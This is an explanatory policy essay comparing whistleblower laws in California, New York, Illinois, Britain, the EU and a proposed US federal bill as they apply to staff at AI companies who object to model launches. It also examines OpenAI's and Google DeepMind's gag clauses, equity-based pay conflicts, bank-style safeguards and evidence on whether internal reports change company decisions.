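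Suppose she wrote to the attorney general in March and the company dismissed her in May. Her team's budget had shrunk and she had missed a deadline, but her manager had also told a colleague that he could no longer trust her after the letter. In California that remark might well be enough to shift the burden of proof to the company, which would then need something like a list of planned job cuts, drawn up before March, with her name on it. In Britain she would have to show that the letter was the sole or principal reason for her dismissal, and could lose even though it clearly played a part. Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive she would have to show only that she had made a protected report and then suffered harm. A court would then presume that the report caused the harm unless the employer proved that it had acted on other, justified grounds.

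An earlier California law, SB 497, created a presumption of retaliation for some actions employers take against workers within 90 days of a protected act. Section 1107.1 does not contain that presumption.

An employee can recover her legal fees if she wins. More usefully, she can ask a court for a temporary order before the case is over, and she needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence, and the company cannot suspend the order by appealing. But the company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct, and it will probably claim that this is the reason for any discipline.

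California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, an amount that a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. A lawsuit is a better deterrent, but the dismissed employee has to bring it.

### New York, Illinois, Britain and the EU

New York's general whistleblower law protects workers who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. It covers every employee and most individual contractors, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Workers must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as an imminent and serious danger. All three people in the example have already told their managers. Since January 2025, Illinois has also protected employees who report similar dangers. Both states have frontier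 AI laws too, and once these are in force (New York's takes effect in January 2027), staff can report breaches of them as ordinary lawbreaking. However, most of the large developers' safety staff work in California, so New York's better rules cover few of them.

British law also covers a fairly wide range of concerns. A worker, a category that includes many contractors and agency workers, can report that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered if she reasonably believes it and thinks that reporting it is in the public interest. She can tell her employer, or a regulator on an official list if the matter falls within that regulator's remit. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, does not seem to be on that list. If it isn't, a Google DeepMind evaluator in London who wrote to the Institute would have to meet the stricter conditions for wider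 disclosures, such as those to the press, including showing that contacting the Institute was reasonable in all the circumstances.

The EU directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, subcontractors' staff and job applicants. Unlike SB 53, it also covers relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Covering relatives would be useful in the Bay Area, where, as the Institute notes, both members of a couple often work in AI. The directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026.

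EU whistleblower law protects reports of breaches of EU law, so it does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no rule. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them by state-of-the-art methods and to reduce systemic risks. The evaluator who thinks 20 attempts are too few could therefore report a breach, on the grounds that the test fell short of the state of the art. This probably handles technical disputes better than California's law does, because she has to judge the quality of a test rather than how many people might die.

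The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose AI models and demand that they restrict or withdraw a model. Its AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, about nine months before the legal protection began. The tool accepts anonymous reports and lets the office send follow-up questions. An employee in San Francisco can presumably use it, but European law would do little to protect her if her Californian employer found out and dismissed her.

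The table shows how the rules would apply to the three people if each worked where the law applies and reported the faulty filter to the proper authority. It assumes that the company has broken no AI-specific law, except in the EU row.

| Law | Risk evaluator | Product engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | Probably not | No |
| New York | Yes | Yes | Usually |
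| Illinois | Yes | Yes | Depends on the contract |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| EU | If the faulty filter breaches the AI Act | Same | Same |
| US federal bill | If the company failed to respond appropriately | Same | Same |

### The federal bill

No American federal whistleblower law was written for employees of AI companies. The leading proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) analyse the bill's text in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a paper for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. Both organisations want Congress to pass the bill, preferably with changes.

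The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report any violation of federal law connected with AI, a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or security weaknesses that might let someone steal the technology. They could report to the US attorney general, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor or colleague with authority to investigate. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back, along with twice the lost pay, interest and compensation. The burden of proof would start with the same "contributing factor" test as California's. The employee would have six years from the retaliation to make a claim, or three years from discovering the relevant facts if that is later, with a limit of ten years. No contract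 could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

The engineer and the contractor would be much better off under this federal bill than under SB 53. The bill has no threshold of 50 casualties, and it applies no matter whose job it was to assess the risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, use the July break-in at Hugging Face as a test case. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen it and warned the government, it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. SB 53 covers autonomous cyberattacks, but she would have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under the federal bill, she would have had to show only a substantial and specific danger to which OpenAI had not responded appropriately.

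That last condition could cause a lot of trouble for employees. Suppose the company answers the engineer's report by adding a sentence about split requests to the model's documentation. He must now prove both that the filter is dangerous and that the added sentence was an inadequate response. Gitau and colleagues know of no comparable statute with this double burden, and want Congress to delete the phrase. The condition has some merit, because staff have less reason to go to the government when the company is already fixing a flaw. But an employee has to decide whether to report before any court has said what an appropriate response is.

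The bill has plenty of support but has made little progress. Twenty-two groups endorsed it in a letter to the chairman of the Senate committee handling it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The House version went to the Education and Workforce Committee, as Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* reports. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

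In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats won both houses in November, but this need not hurt the bill, since half of its original sponsors are Democrats.

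### Rival federal drafts

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who co-sponsors the whistleblower bill, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The draft has its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues consider it a step forward only "to an extent" and still regard Grassley's bill as the strongest proposal.

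For three years, the draft would also override state laws on how companies build AI models. It was later split into 11 bills. Its safety rules are in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Trahan's office says this bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Congress could weaken protection for staff by overriding SB 53, even if it left California's whistleblower sections alone. The engineer's claim depends on SB 53's duties, because without them the company may have broken no law for him to report. New federal duties could fill that gap, since section 1102.5 also protects reports of breaches of federal law. But if Congress also removed section 1107.1, the evaluator would need an equally strong federal clause to protect reports of a danger that breaks no law.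 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that by November Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than its own. That change would presumably protect the stronger state rules.

### Critics who want more

Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, sees no real downside in Grassley's bill. "At most, it doesn't go far enough," he said on the Lawfare podcast *A Right to Warn*.

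One gap in the bill is that it would not protect outside testers who want to report a developer, because they don't work for that developer. Researchers at independent evaluation groups often test a model before its release under a partnership in which the developer doesn't pay them. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement, which would include embedded evaluators. This matters because a developer can punish outsiders without dismissing anyone, by ending their access.

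The bill would also leave companies free to ask staff to sign confidentiality agreements that appear to forbid reporting, though it would stop companies from enforcing them against anyone who has made a protected report. An employee who doesn't know that the agreement is unenforceable may stay silent. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that found this effect. In securities law, the SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits such agreements, whether or not they silence anyone. One case under that rule ended in an $18 million penalty. SB 53 goes further than the federal bill by forbidding developers to make contracts or policies that prevent protected reports and requiring them to tell covered employees about their rights.

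Work visas are another deterrent. Many AI researchers in the United States can stay only as long as their employer sponsors them, so losing a job may mean leaving the country. Gitau and colleagues would treat withdrawing sponsorship in response to a report as retaliation, and would let the employee stay and work while the complaint is pending. They also want fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. A company with $500 million in revenue could be fined up to $5 million per violation, compared with $10,000 in California.

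Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* argues for protecting staff who report that their company has bypassed its own procedures, and mentions OpenAI's rushed tests of GPT-4o. Such a rule would help a reviewer whose company cut a promised ten days of testing to four. It would not have covered the people who complained to the press about the GPT-4o tests, because the bill protects only reports made to officials or inside the company.

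### The fear of leaked secrets

Companies worry that these protections could expose sensitive material. If an evaluator has to hand over a working attack to prove her point, a state attorney general's staff may have no secure way to store it, and government offices get hacked. The "reasonable cause to believe" standard also protects people who turn out to be wrong, so a company could lose control of a valuable secret because of a mistaken fear. And a court order reinstating a dismissed employee could restore her access to the model weights during the lawsuit.

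These are better reasons to control how people report than to leave them unprotected. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill protects someone who publishes model weights or gives a trade secret to a newspaper. A judge could presumably restore an employee's pay and position without restoring access to every system. The government could also give the attorney general's office secure systems and staff who understand AI, as the Institute for Law and AI recommends for California. Most reports shouldn't need to include a trade secret. The engineer could write that the filter fails when a user splits a question into parts, and offer to show an official in person.

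Since 2016, a federal trade-secrets law has given immunity to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. An evaluator who reported such a danger might therefore win her job back under SB 53 and still have to defend herself against a trade-secret claim. Congress could extend the immunity to confidential reports of serious danger. Companies would lose little protection beyond what they already lose when someone reports a crime.

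Public disclosure is a harder problem. Gitau and colleagues would protect it if any of three conditions held: earlier reports had not led to adequate action within a reasonable time, the danger was imminent and serious, or the person reasonably believed that reporting through the proper channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. The protection would not cover classified information. They acknowledge that no American law lets employees go directly to the public in this way, though the EU directive does under broadly similar conditions.

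The futility condition seems too loose for AI secrets. After reading about Lochridge, almost any objector could reasonably believe that the official channels were futile, and could then give a journalist the details of an attack that a regulator might have stopped quietly. The condition about earlier reports is easier to defend, particularly with a fixed deadline. The EU gives authorities three months to respond, or six in justified cases, which is too slow for a launch planned for next week. For a serious danger, a law could protect a public warning if officials haven't replied within 48 hours, but not the disclosure of an attack's working details.

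## The case for protecting the dissenter's pay and equity

A retaliation case can take years, and a dismissed reviewer has to pay her rent and her lawyer in the meantime. People who want to protect pay and equity first think most reviewers will realize this before they object. They expect few reviewers to use a right to dissent or to write to the attorney general while doing so can cost them most of their wealth. They also worry that a reviewer who owns shares in the company gains from the launches she reviews, which gives her a reason to find the test results reassuring even if nobody threatens her.

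### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. They also had to keep the agreement secret, so they could not explain their silence. Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted by Willison, first reported the agreement and wrote that anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the promise, could lose even their vested equity, which they already owned.

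When they joined, staff agreed to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their units. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over past events, so even a careful reader would not have expected a lifelong ban on criticism. *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the ban was unenforceable because contract law generally does not let one side add surprise terms without giving something in return. But an employee with 60 days to decide could not be confident that a court would agree.

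OpenAI's equity units also had no public market, and employees could sell them only in sales that the company organised. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Vox later reported that the company had moved from threatening to cancel equity to threatening to block its sale.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign. Gantt's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* values his equity at about $1.7 million, and AIWI values it at about $2 million. He estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so refusing could gain him only the freedom to criticise OpenAI without revealing its secrets. He wrote at the time that he wasn't sure the sacrifice had been worth it.

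Soon after Vox published its first report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles reports that OpenAI also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual, meaning it also stopped the company from criticising the employee. Mutual clauses are probably most common when senior people, who may know the most, negotiate their departures.

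Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity, but it took press coverage. Altman's claim not to have known is also disputed. Business Insider reports that in April 2023 he signed the incorporation papers of the company that handles OpenAI's equity, and that those papers gave the company very wide powers over the equity. His signature does not prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many papers without reading them closely. According to Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher now at Anthropic, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about his knowledge and involvement.

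*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a list that outsiders compiled in 2024, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements. Only five had publicly reported their release when the list appeared. Some may have kept quiet out of caution. One former employee realised that OpenAI had released him from the ban on criticism but not from the duty to keep the agreement secret, so he had to ask the company for permission to mention it.

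In July 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley said OpenAI's practices appeared to deter whistleblowers from speaking up and collecting rewards, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI had changed the agreements and how often staff had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. The SEC does not seem to have announced any action against OpenAI since. It still enforces the rule against such agreements, and in May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements for senior staff, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

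The agreements show that an AI company was willing to use equity to buy silence, but not how much criticism they prevented. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, signed the release and later wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She thought confidentiality agreements and the informal power of AI companies did more to suppress criticism. A company can become less willing to collaborate with a critic, for example, or make life harder for her friends who still work there. However, Barnes had sold her equity the year before the affair became public, and it had not occurred to her that the company might take it back. Someone who knew about the threat and still had $2 million at stake might have behaved differently.

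### A lifelong clause at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, a similar promise came to light at Google DeepMind in London, in papers that staff had signed while joining or working there. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* gives the fullest account. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned for similar reasons, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it had no exception for protected disclosures. He had complained about it formally in September, without result.

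Other British staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform. On 30 October a Google executive told them the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson announced that new contracts no longer continued the ban after employment ends.

Google did not amend its existing contracts. A researcher who joined in 2024 and leaves in 2027 will still have a lifelong ban on criticising the company in her contract, though Google has assured staff internally that it won't enforce it. One who joins now will be free to criticise Google after leaving, but not while she works there. Current staff also wanted the clause removed from existing contracts, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. Google would give up very little by removing it if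 it does not intend to enforce it.

British law already voids a contract clause where it would prevent a protected disclosure. But a researcher who only wants to say publicly that a launch was careless may not be making a protected disclosure, and would have to consider the cost of a lawsuit against Google. Staff told the Washington Post that even an unenforceable clause could intimidate people.

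The Google dispute exposes a gap in OpenAI's remedy. OpenAI fixed the documents that people sign when they leave, but that would not have affected a promise they made when they joined. However, Liguori and Kirsch left Google over military contracts, not an overruled safety review, and nobody has reported that Google threatened anyone's equity.

### Illustration: losing a $4 million grant

An AI company pays an evaluator a salary of $300,000 and gives her a $4 million equity grant that vests evenly over four years, or about $83,000 a month. After 18 months, she objects to a launch and the company dismisses her. By then $1.5 million has vested, and she loses the other $2.5 million. OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested equity would protect only the $1.5 million.

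A dissenter who forfeits equity loses more if the share price rises, which is most likely if the product whose launch she opposed sells well. She therefore loses most when customers and colleagues are most inclined to think she was wrong.

She may also have trouble spending the $1.5 million she kept in equity. Suppose the company holds one share sale a year and lets each former employee sell up to $500,000 worth. At a constant price, she would need three sales to sell all her shares, and the first might be eleven months away. Her lawyer will expect payment before then. If the company can exclude her from the sales altogether, she may have to wait until the company goes public.

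A court victory may not make up the difference. The federal bill would give a successful employee twice her lost pay, but Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether this would include equity. A court might decide that the value of shares in a private company is too speculative to count. The table assumes that she wins after two years and does not return to the company, and that the share price changed soon after her dismissal. It leaves out interest, tax, legal fees, other damages and anything she earns elsewhere.

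| Share price | Unvested equity lost | Total loss, with two years' salary | Result if double back pay covers salary only | Result if it also covers equity due to vest in those two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | $1.25m | $1.85m | $0.65m worse off | $1.35m better off |
| Stays the same | $2.5m | $3.1m | $1.9m worse off | $2.1m better off |
| Doubles | $5m | $5.6m | $4.4m worse off | $3.6m better off |

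If the share price stays constant, whether "pay" includes equity makes a $4 million difference to the dissenter. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to add a sentence that expressly names equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation. That sentence should also mention unvested equity, which a company can take from her without a clawback by dismissing her.

She could find another job within a month, perhaps with a larger grant, since experienced AI evaluators are in demand. This is probably the best reason to think the table exaggerates. But a company that wants quick launches may not hire someone known for obstructing one. AIWI followed six named whistleblowers from AI and other large technology companies. Three founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company he complained about. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases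 and about £10,000 in compensation, and is still unemployed. Six cases of people who chose to go public don't show what usually happens, but a reviewer deciding whether to object will hear about Krupski's case.

### How banks pay the people who check them

Bank regulators dealt with this conflict of interest after the 2008 financial crisis. A risk manager whose bonus depends on a trading desk's profits has a reason to approve its trades. In its 2009 principles for sound pay, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, therefore holds that banks should pay risk and control staff independently of the business areas they oversee.

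Article 92 of the EU's 2013 Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to pay control staff according to how well they meet the objectives of their own function, regardless of the performance of the business they control. The board's remuneration committee must directly oversee the pay of the most senior risk and compliance officers.

Guidelines from the European Banking Authority recommend that banks give control staff mostly fixed pay. When setting their bonuses, banks should disregard the results of business decisions the staff took part in, such as the approval of a new product. Approving a new product is very close to what a safety reviewer does. Under a similar rule, an AI company could reward a reviewer for finding a flaw in a filter or designing a better test, but not for the sales of a model she had cleared.

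EU law also limits a banker's variable pay to the amount of her fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders agree. The evaluator in the illustration gets $1 million a year in equity, more than three times her salary. Shares that she forfeits on dismissal would probably count as variable pay, so a European bank could not give even its traders that ratio of equity to salary.

The bank model only partly fits AI companies. A large bank has many businesses, so its risk manager can own some of the bank's shares without her finances depending much on the one desk she checks. At an AI company, a single model may determine the share price, so safety staff who are financially independent of the product must also be largely independent of the company's equity. It is also hard to show that the pay rules made banks safer, because regulators tightened capital requirements and many other rules in the same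 years.

### Five safeguards

**Bonuses that do not depend on launch dates** are the simplest protection to introduce. A company can base a reviewer's bonus on the quality of her tests and the problems she finds, and pay it on the same day whether or not the model launches. But equity also rewards a launch. If a launch raises the share price by 10%, a reviewer with $4 million of vested and unvested shares gains $400,000, more than her annual salary. The company could promise reviewers a fixed sum in cash every year instead of equity, or let them exchange their shares for cash at the current price.

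Some reviewers would welcome the chance to divest. Barnes sold her OpenAI equity to avoid a real or apparent conflict with METR's work, and would have sold it earlier if OpenAI had allowed more frequent sales. OpenAI also did not let her donate the equity, so in 2021 she made a binding pledge to give away 80% of whatever she eventually received from it.

The independent safety officer, who is outside the product line, could conduct objectors' performance reviews. The board's safety committee could then look for retaliation by comparing each objector's ratings before and after the objection, over at least two annual reviews.

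With **continued vesting during a dispute**, a reviewer who claims retaliation would keep earning her equity until an independent person had decided the claim. If that took nine months, the evaluator in the illustration would earn another $750,000. Alternatively, the company could give all her unvested shares to a third party to hold for whoever won. AIWI notes that the federal bill provides relief only after the employee has won. In *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), AIWI and CARMA propose letting courts order relief earlier when they find reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. California already allows temporary orders, and a judge could presumably use one to keep her shares vesting.

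**Severance without silence** would let a company pay a departing employee to give up her legal claims, but not her right to criticize the company. An employer has a legitimate interest in ending a dispute, and a waiver of claims is enough to do that. Closing the gap at Google DeepMind would require applying the same rule to the contracts people sign when they join.

**Independent legal funds** would pay for advice before a reviewer objects, when it is most useful. AIWI recommends getting legal help even before raising a concern internally. It runs a directory of lawyers who work for free, and it lists The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, as a partner. As far as AIWI could tell, only three of its six named whistleblowers had legal support, though others may have had help they did not disclose.

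A fund could also replace some of the lost equity. *AI and integrity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests offering whistleblowers half of what they lose. The evaluator in the illustration would get $1.25 million, so a fund of $10 million could help eight people like her, or four if the share price had doubled. The federal bill offers no cash rewards, as Princeton CITP points out, so a private fund would not duplicate anything in it. AI companies could contribute to the fund as long as they had no say in whom it helped and could not find out who had applied.

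AI companies have made the most progress on severance. OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers in 2024. In the 2024 and 2025 editions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause existed, though it has since rewritten the policy. Google has made the narrower change for new hires. No large AI developer appears to have publicly adopted any of the other four safeguards. Some may have internal rules about reviewers' bonuses, but job applicants would have to ask about them.

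### Cost, abuse and reviewers with no stake

If 100 reviewers each receive $1 million a year in equity, paying them in cash instead would take $100 million a year. The largest developers could afford this, but a start-up that pays in shares because it has little cash could not. That start-up could still change who reviews the evaluators' performance and rewrite its exit papers for almost nothing. Continued vesting is also cheaper than it looks, because the company has already set aside the shares for that employee and would only be delaying their cancellation.

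Abuse is a more serious problem. Suppose an engineer expects to be fired in March for poor work. In February he writes a one-page memo objecting to a launch, then claims retaliation when the company dismisses him and collects $83,000 a month while someone investigates. If the investigation lasts a year, he receives about $1 million. Colleagues would soon notice, and executives would start to suspect every objector of doing the same.

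A company could reduce the abuse by protecting only people who objected before their manager began a formal performance process. But a manager who saw an objection coming could start the process early. Having a third party hold the shares works better, because the engineer would get nothing unless he won his case. An honest objector would also get nothing while her case was pending, and a legal fund would help most then, because it could pay her lawyer.

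The last objection is that reviewers with no stake in the company's success will be too cautious, because people will blame them for a launch that goes badly, but they lose nothing from a needless delay. Shares also give a reviewer some reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company. A researcher offered a fixed salary for safety work may instead take a job outside safety that comes with $4 million in equity.

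The European guidelines allow a middle course, in which control staff's bonuses depend partly on the whole bank's results. An AI company could pay a reviewer mainly in cash and give her a small grant of shares that she cannot sell for several years. She would then care whether the company prospered but gain little from a jump in the share price on launch day. Suppose she gets $850,000 a year in cash in place of most of her equity, and $150,000 a year in shares. After four years she would hold shares worth $600,000 at the original price, and a 10% rise would add $60,000. That could still influence her, but a month's delay would no longer put more than a year's salary in doubt.

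## Do internal reports change decisions?

A reviewer who risks her job and shares by objecting to a launch will want to know whether objections change decisions. No AI company appears to have published figures on this. The best evidence comes from other industries, and most of it concerns fraud, harassment and bad loans.

### Hotline reports and later lawsuits

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) is probably the largest study of internal reporting. It covers nearly two million reports made through the internal systems of more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX, the commercial service that Anthropic chose for its anonymous channel.

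The number of reports a company receives is hard to interpret on its own. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* explains that a high count could mean a lot of misconduct, while a low one could mean that staff think reporting is futile. Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports had fewer government fines and lawsuits, and paid less in them, according to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre. In a 2018 law school blog post, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, they argue that a high count reflects managers' efforts to address problems early.

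The correlation does not prove that the reports prevented lawsuits. A well-run company may break fewer laws and also encourage staff to speak up, in which case the reports may contribute little. Or a company that expects to be sued may discourage written complaints, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use them in court. It would then have few reports and many lawsuits even if reporting had no effect.

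Even if reports do prevent lawsuits, that is only limited reassurance for safety reviewers. When an employee reports a supervisor for theft, the company gains by acting, and usually no executive wants the theft to continue. A reviewer who objects to a launch is asking executives to give up something they want. A hotline could therefore work very well for theft and fail almost completely for launches, and a study that pools all kinds of reports would not show the difference.

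AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells reporting software. Among companies that had lost money through misconduct, a third said they had uncovered over 80% of the loss through their reporting channels. These are the companies' own estimates, but they make it plausible that managers learn a good deal from internal reports.

### What the SEC's award figures can show

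About 60% of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 were current or former insiders at the organisation they reported (SEC, 2021). More than 75% of those insiders had raised the problem internally, or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew about it, before they went to the SEC.

AIWI says that three quarters of all SEC award recipients had reported internally, which is too high. The SEC's figure of at least three quarters covers only insiders, who made up about 60% of recipients. The rest were outsiders, such as defrauded investors, so the SEC's figures support a share of at least 45% of all recipients. Even that share includes some people who had told nobody because they believed their managers already knew. The numbers are also fairly small. The SEC had rewarded 106 people by its 2020 report and 214 by its 2021 report, so about 108 people received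 awards that year, roughly 65 of them insiders. Two years earlier there were only eight recipients, seven of whom had told their company, according to SEC (2019).

These figures suggest that most insiders try their employer first, but they don't show how often the employer acts on the report. The SEC pays only for tips that lead to penalties of more than $1 million, so its recipients come from companies that left a problem uncorrected. Suppose that 400 insiders win awards and 300 of them had first reported internally. Companies might have received 3,000 internal reports in total and dealt properly with the other 2,700, or received 330 and dealt properly with the other 30. The SEC would publish the same 75% in both cases, although internal reporting worked 90% of the time in the first and 9% in the second.

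The rewards could also distort the answers. The SEC may pay more to someone who used an internal channel, so a claimant has a reason to mention every conversation with a manager.

The SEC has stopped publishing the figure. Platt, a law professor, noticed in *Going Dark(er)* (2023) that the 2022 report omitted it without explanation, although every report since 2014 had included it. Platt offers several possible reasons, including a shortage of staff and unreliable records. If the records are unreliable, the older percentages are doubtful too. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) still omits the figure, though it gives the number of recipients (48) and tips (about 27,000, some 12,000 of them from two people).

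### Banks with powerful risk officers

There is better evidence about independent review. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied whether banks took less dangerous risks when their risk managers had more standing. Their sample was 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of American banking assets at the end of 2007.

For each year from 1994 to 2009, they scored each bank on six things:

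- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the bank's five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average

Ellul and Yerramilli used a statistical method to combine the six into one index. Their main measure of danger was tail risk, which they defined as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It was 4.7% for a typical bank in a typical year.

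Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, a smaller share of bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better shareholder returns during the financial crisis of the next two years. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself in different years from 1995 to 2010. After they adjusted for factors such as size and recent performance, a bank tended to have lower tail risk in the year after a higher score.

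The risk officer's standing seems to matter, not only the existence of the post. Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them had one by 2008, so having one no longer distinguished careful banks from reckless ones by the time of the crisis. Across the whole period, the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the yearly records. Ellul and Yerramilli considered whether banks appoint risk managers without real power only to satisfy supervisors. If that were the full explanation, the index should have had no relation to tail risk. They also cite research that found fewer loan defaults at mortgage lenders where the risk manager received a larger share of the top executives' pay.

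A rival explanation is that cautious banks both take fewer risks and give their risk officers more status. Some of the study's results fit this rather well. Banks with high tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade, as if the shock had not changed their habits. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not entirely explain their findings, but they think both explanations are partly true and very hard to separate.

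This is probably the strongest statistical evidence for any of the four views, because it measures the standing of an internal critic and compares the same banks over time. However, it does not count objections. A high-scoring bank may have been safer because its risk officer blocked bad trades, or because traders didn't propose them, knowing they would have to face her. For preventing disasters, it doesn't much matter which. Nobody can repeat the study for AI, since there are only a handful of large developers and they have not been releasing powerful models for long.

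### Counting dissents at the NRC and NASA

The two dissent procedures at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) should provide a more direct test, because each starts with an objection and ends with a decision. But staff rarely use them. Nuclear News reported about ten cases a year or fewer, so five years would yield at most about 50. If, hypothetically, the NRC had changed its position in 10 of those 50 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between 11% and 33%.

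Any such count would also be hard to interpret. It would miss successes in which a manager hears that an engineer is about to file an objection and fixes the document first. It would also miss cases in which an engineer keeps quiet because she fears for her career. An official can also reject an objection but order staff to explain the disputed point more clearly, which the agency records as a change even though the objector may call it a defeat.

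An outsider could try to count outcomes in the NRC's published files, but these may not be typical because publication depends on both the objector and management. NASA does not seem to publish a count of its Formal Dissents or their results.

### What AI companies disclose

None of the six AI companies that AIWI rates has published outcomes from its reporting system, and none appears to have published how often it meets its own deadlines for answering reports.

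AIWI's list of figures that companies could publish includes the number of reports, their outcomes, how satisfied the reporters were, how many appealed, what share of reports were anonymous, and whether staff know about the system and trust it. AIWI warns that a low number of reports is not necessarily good news. Some of the AI insiders it interviewed suspected that a report would achieve nothing or even be a trap, which may be why staff don't report. One former insider claimed that managers automatically found out if someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. The interviews show that a company could receive no reports even when many of its staff are worried. They don't show how common such suspicions are, because people who talk to a whistleblower charity are probably more distrustful than their colleagues.

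These figures would be welcome, but most of them would not show a reviewer whether internal reports change decisions. A company could receive 40 reports and resolve them all to the reporters' satisfaction, but only after the relevant models were on sale.

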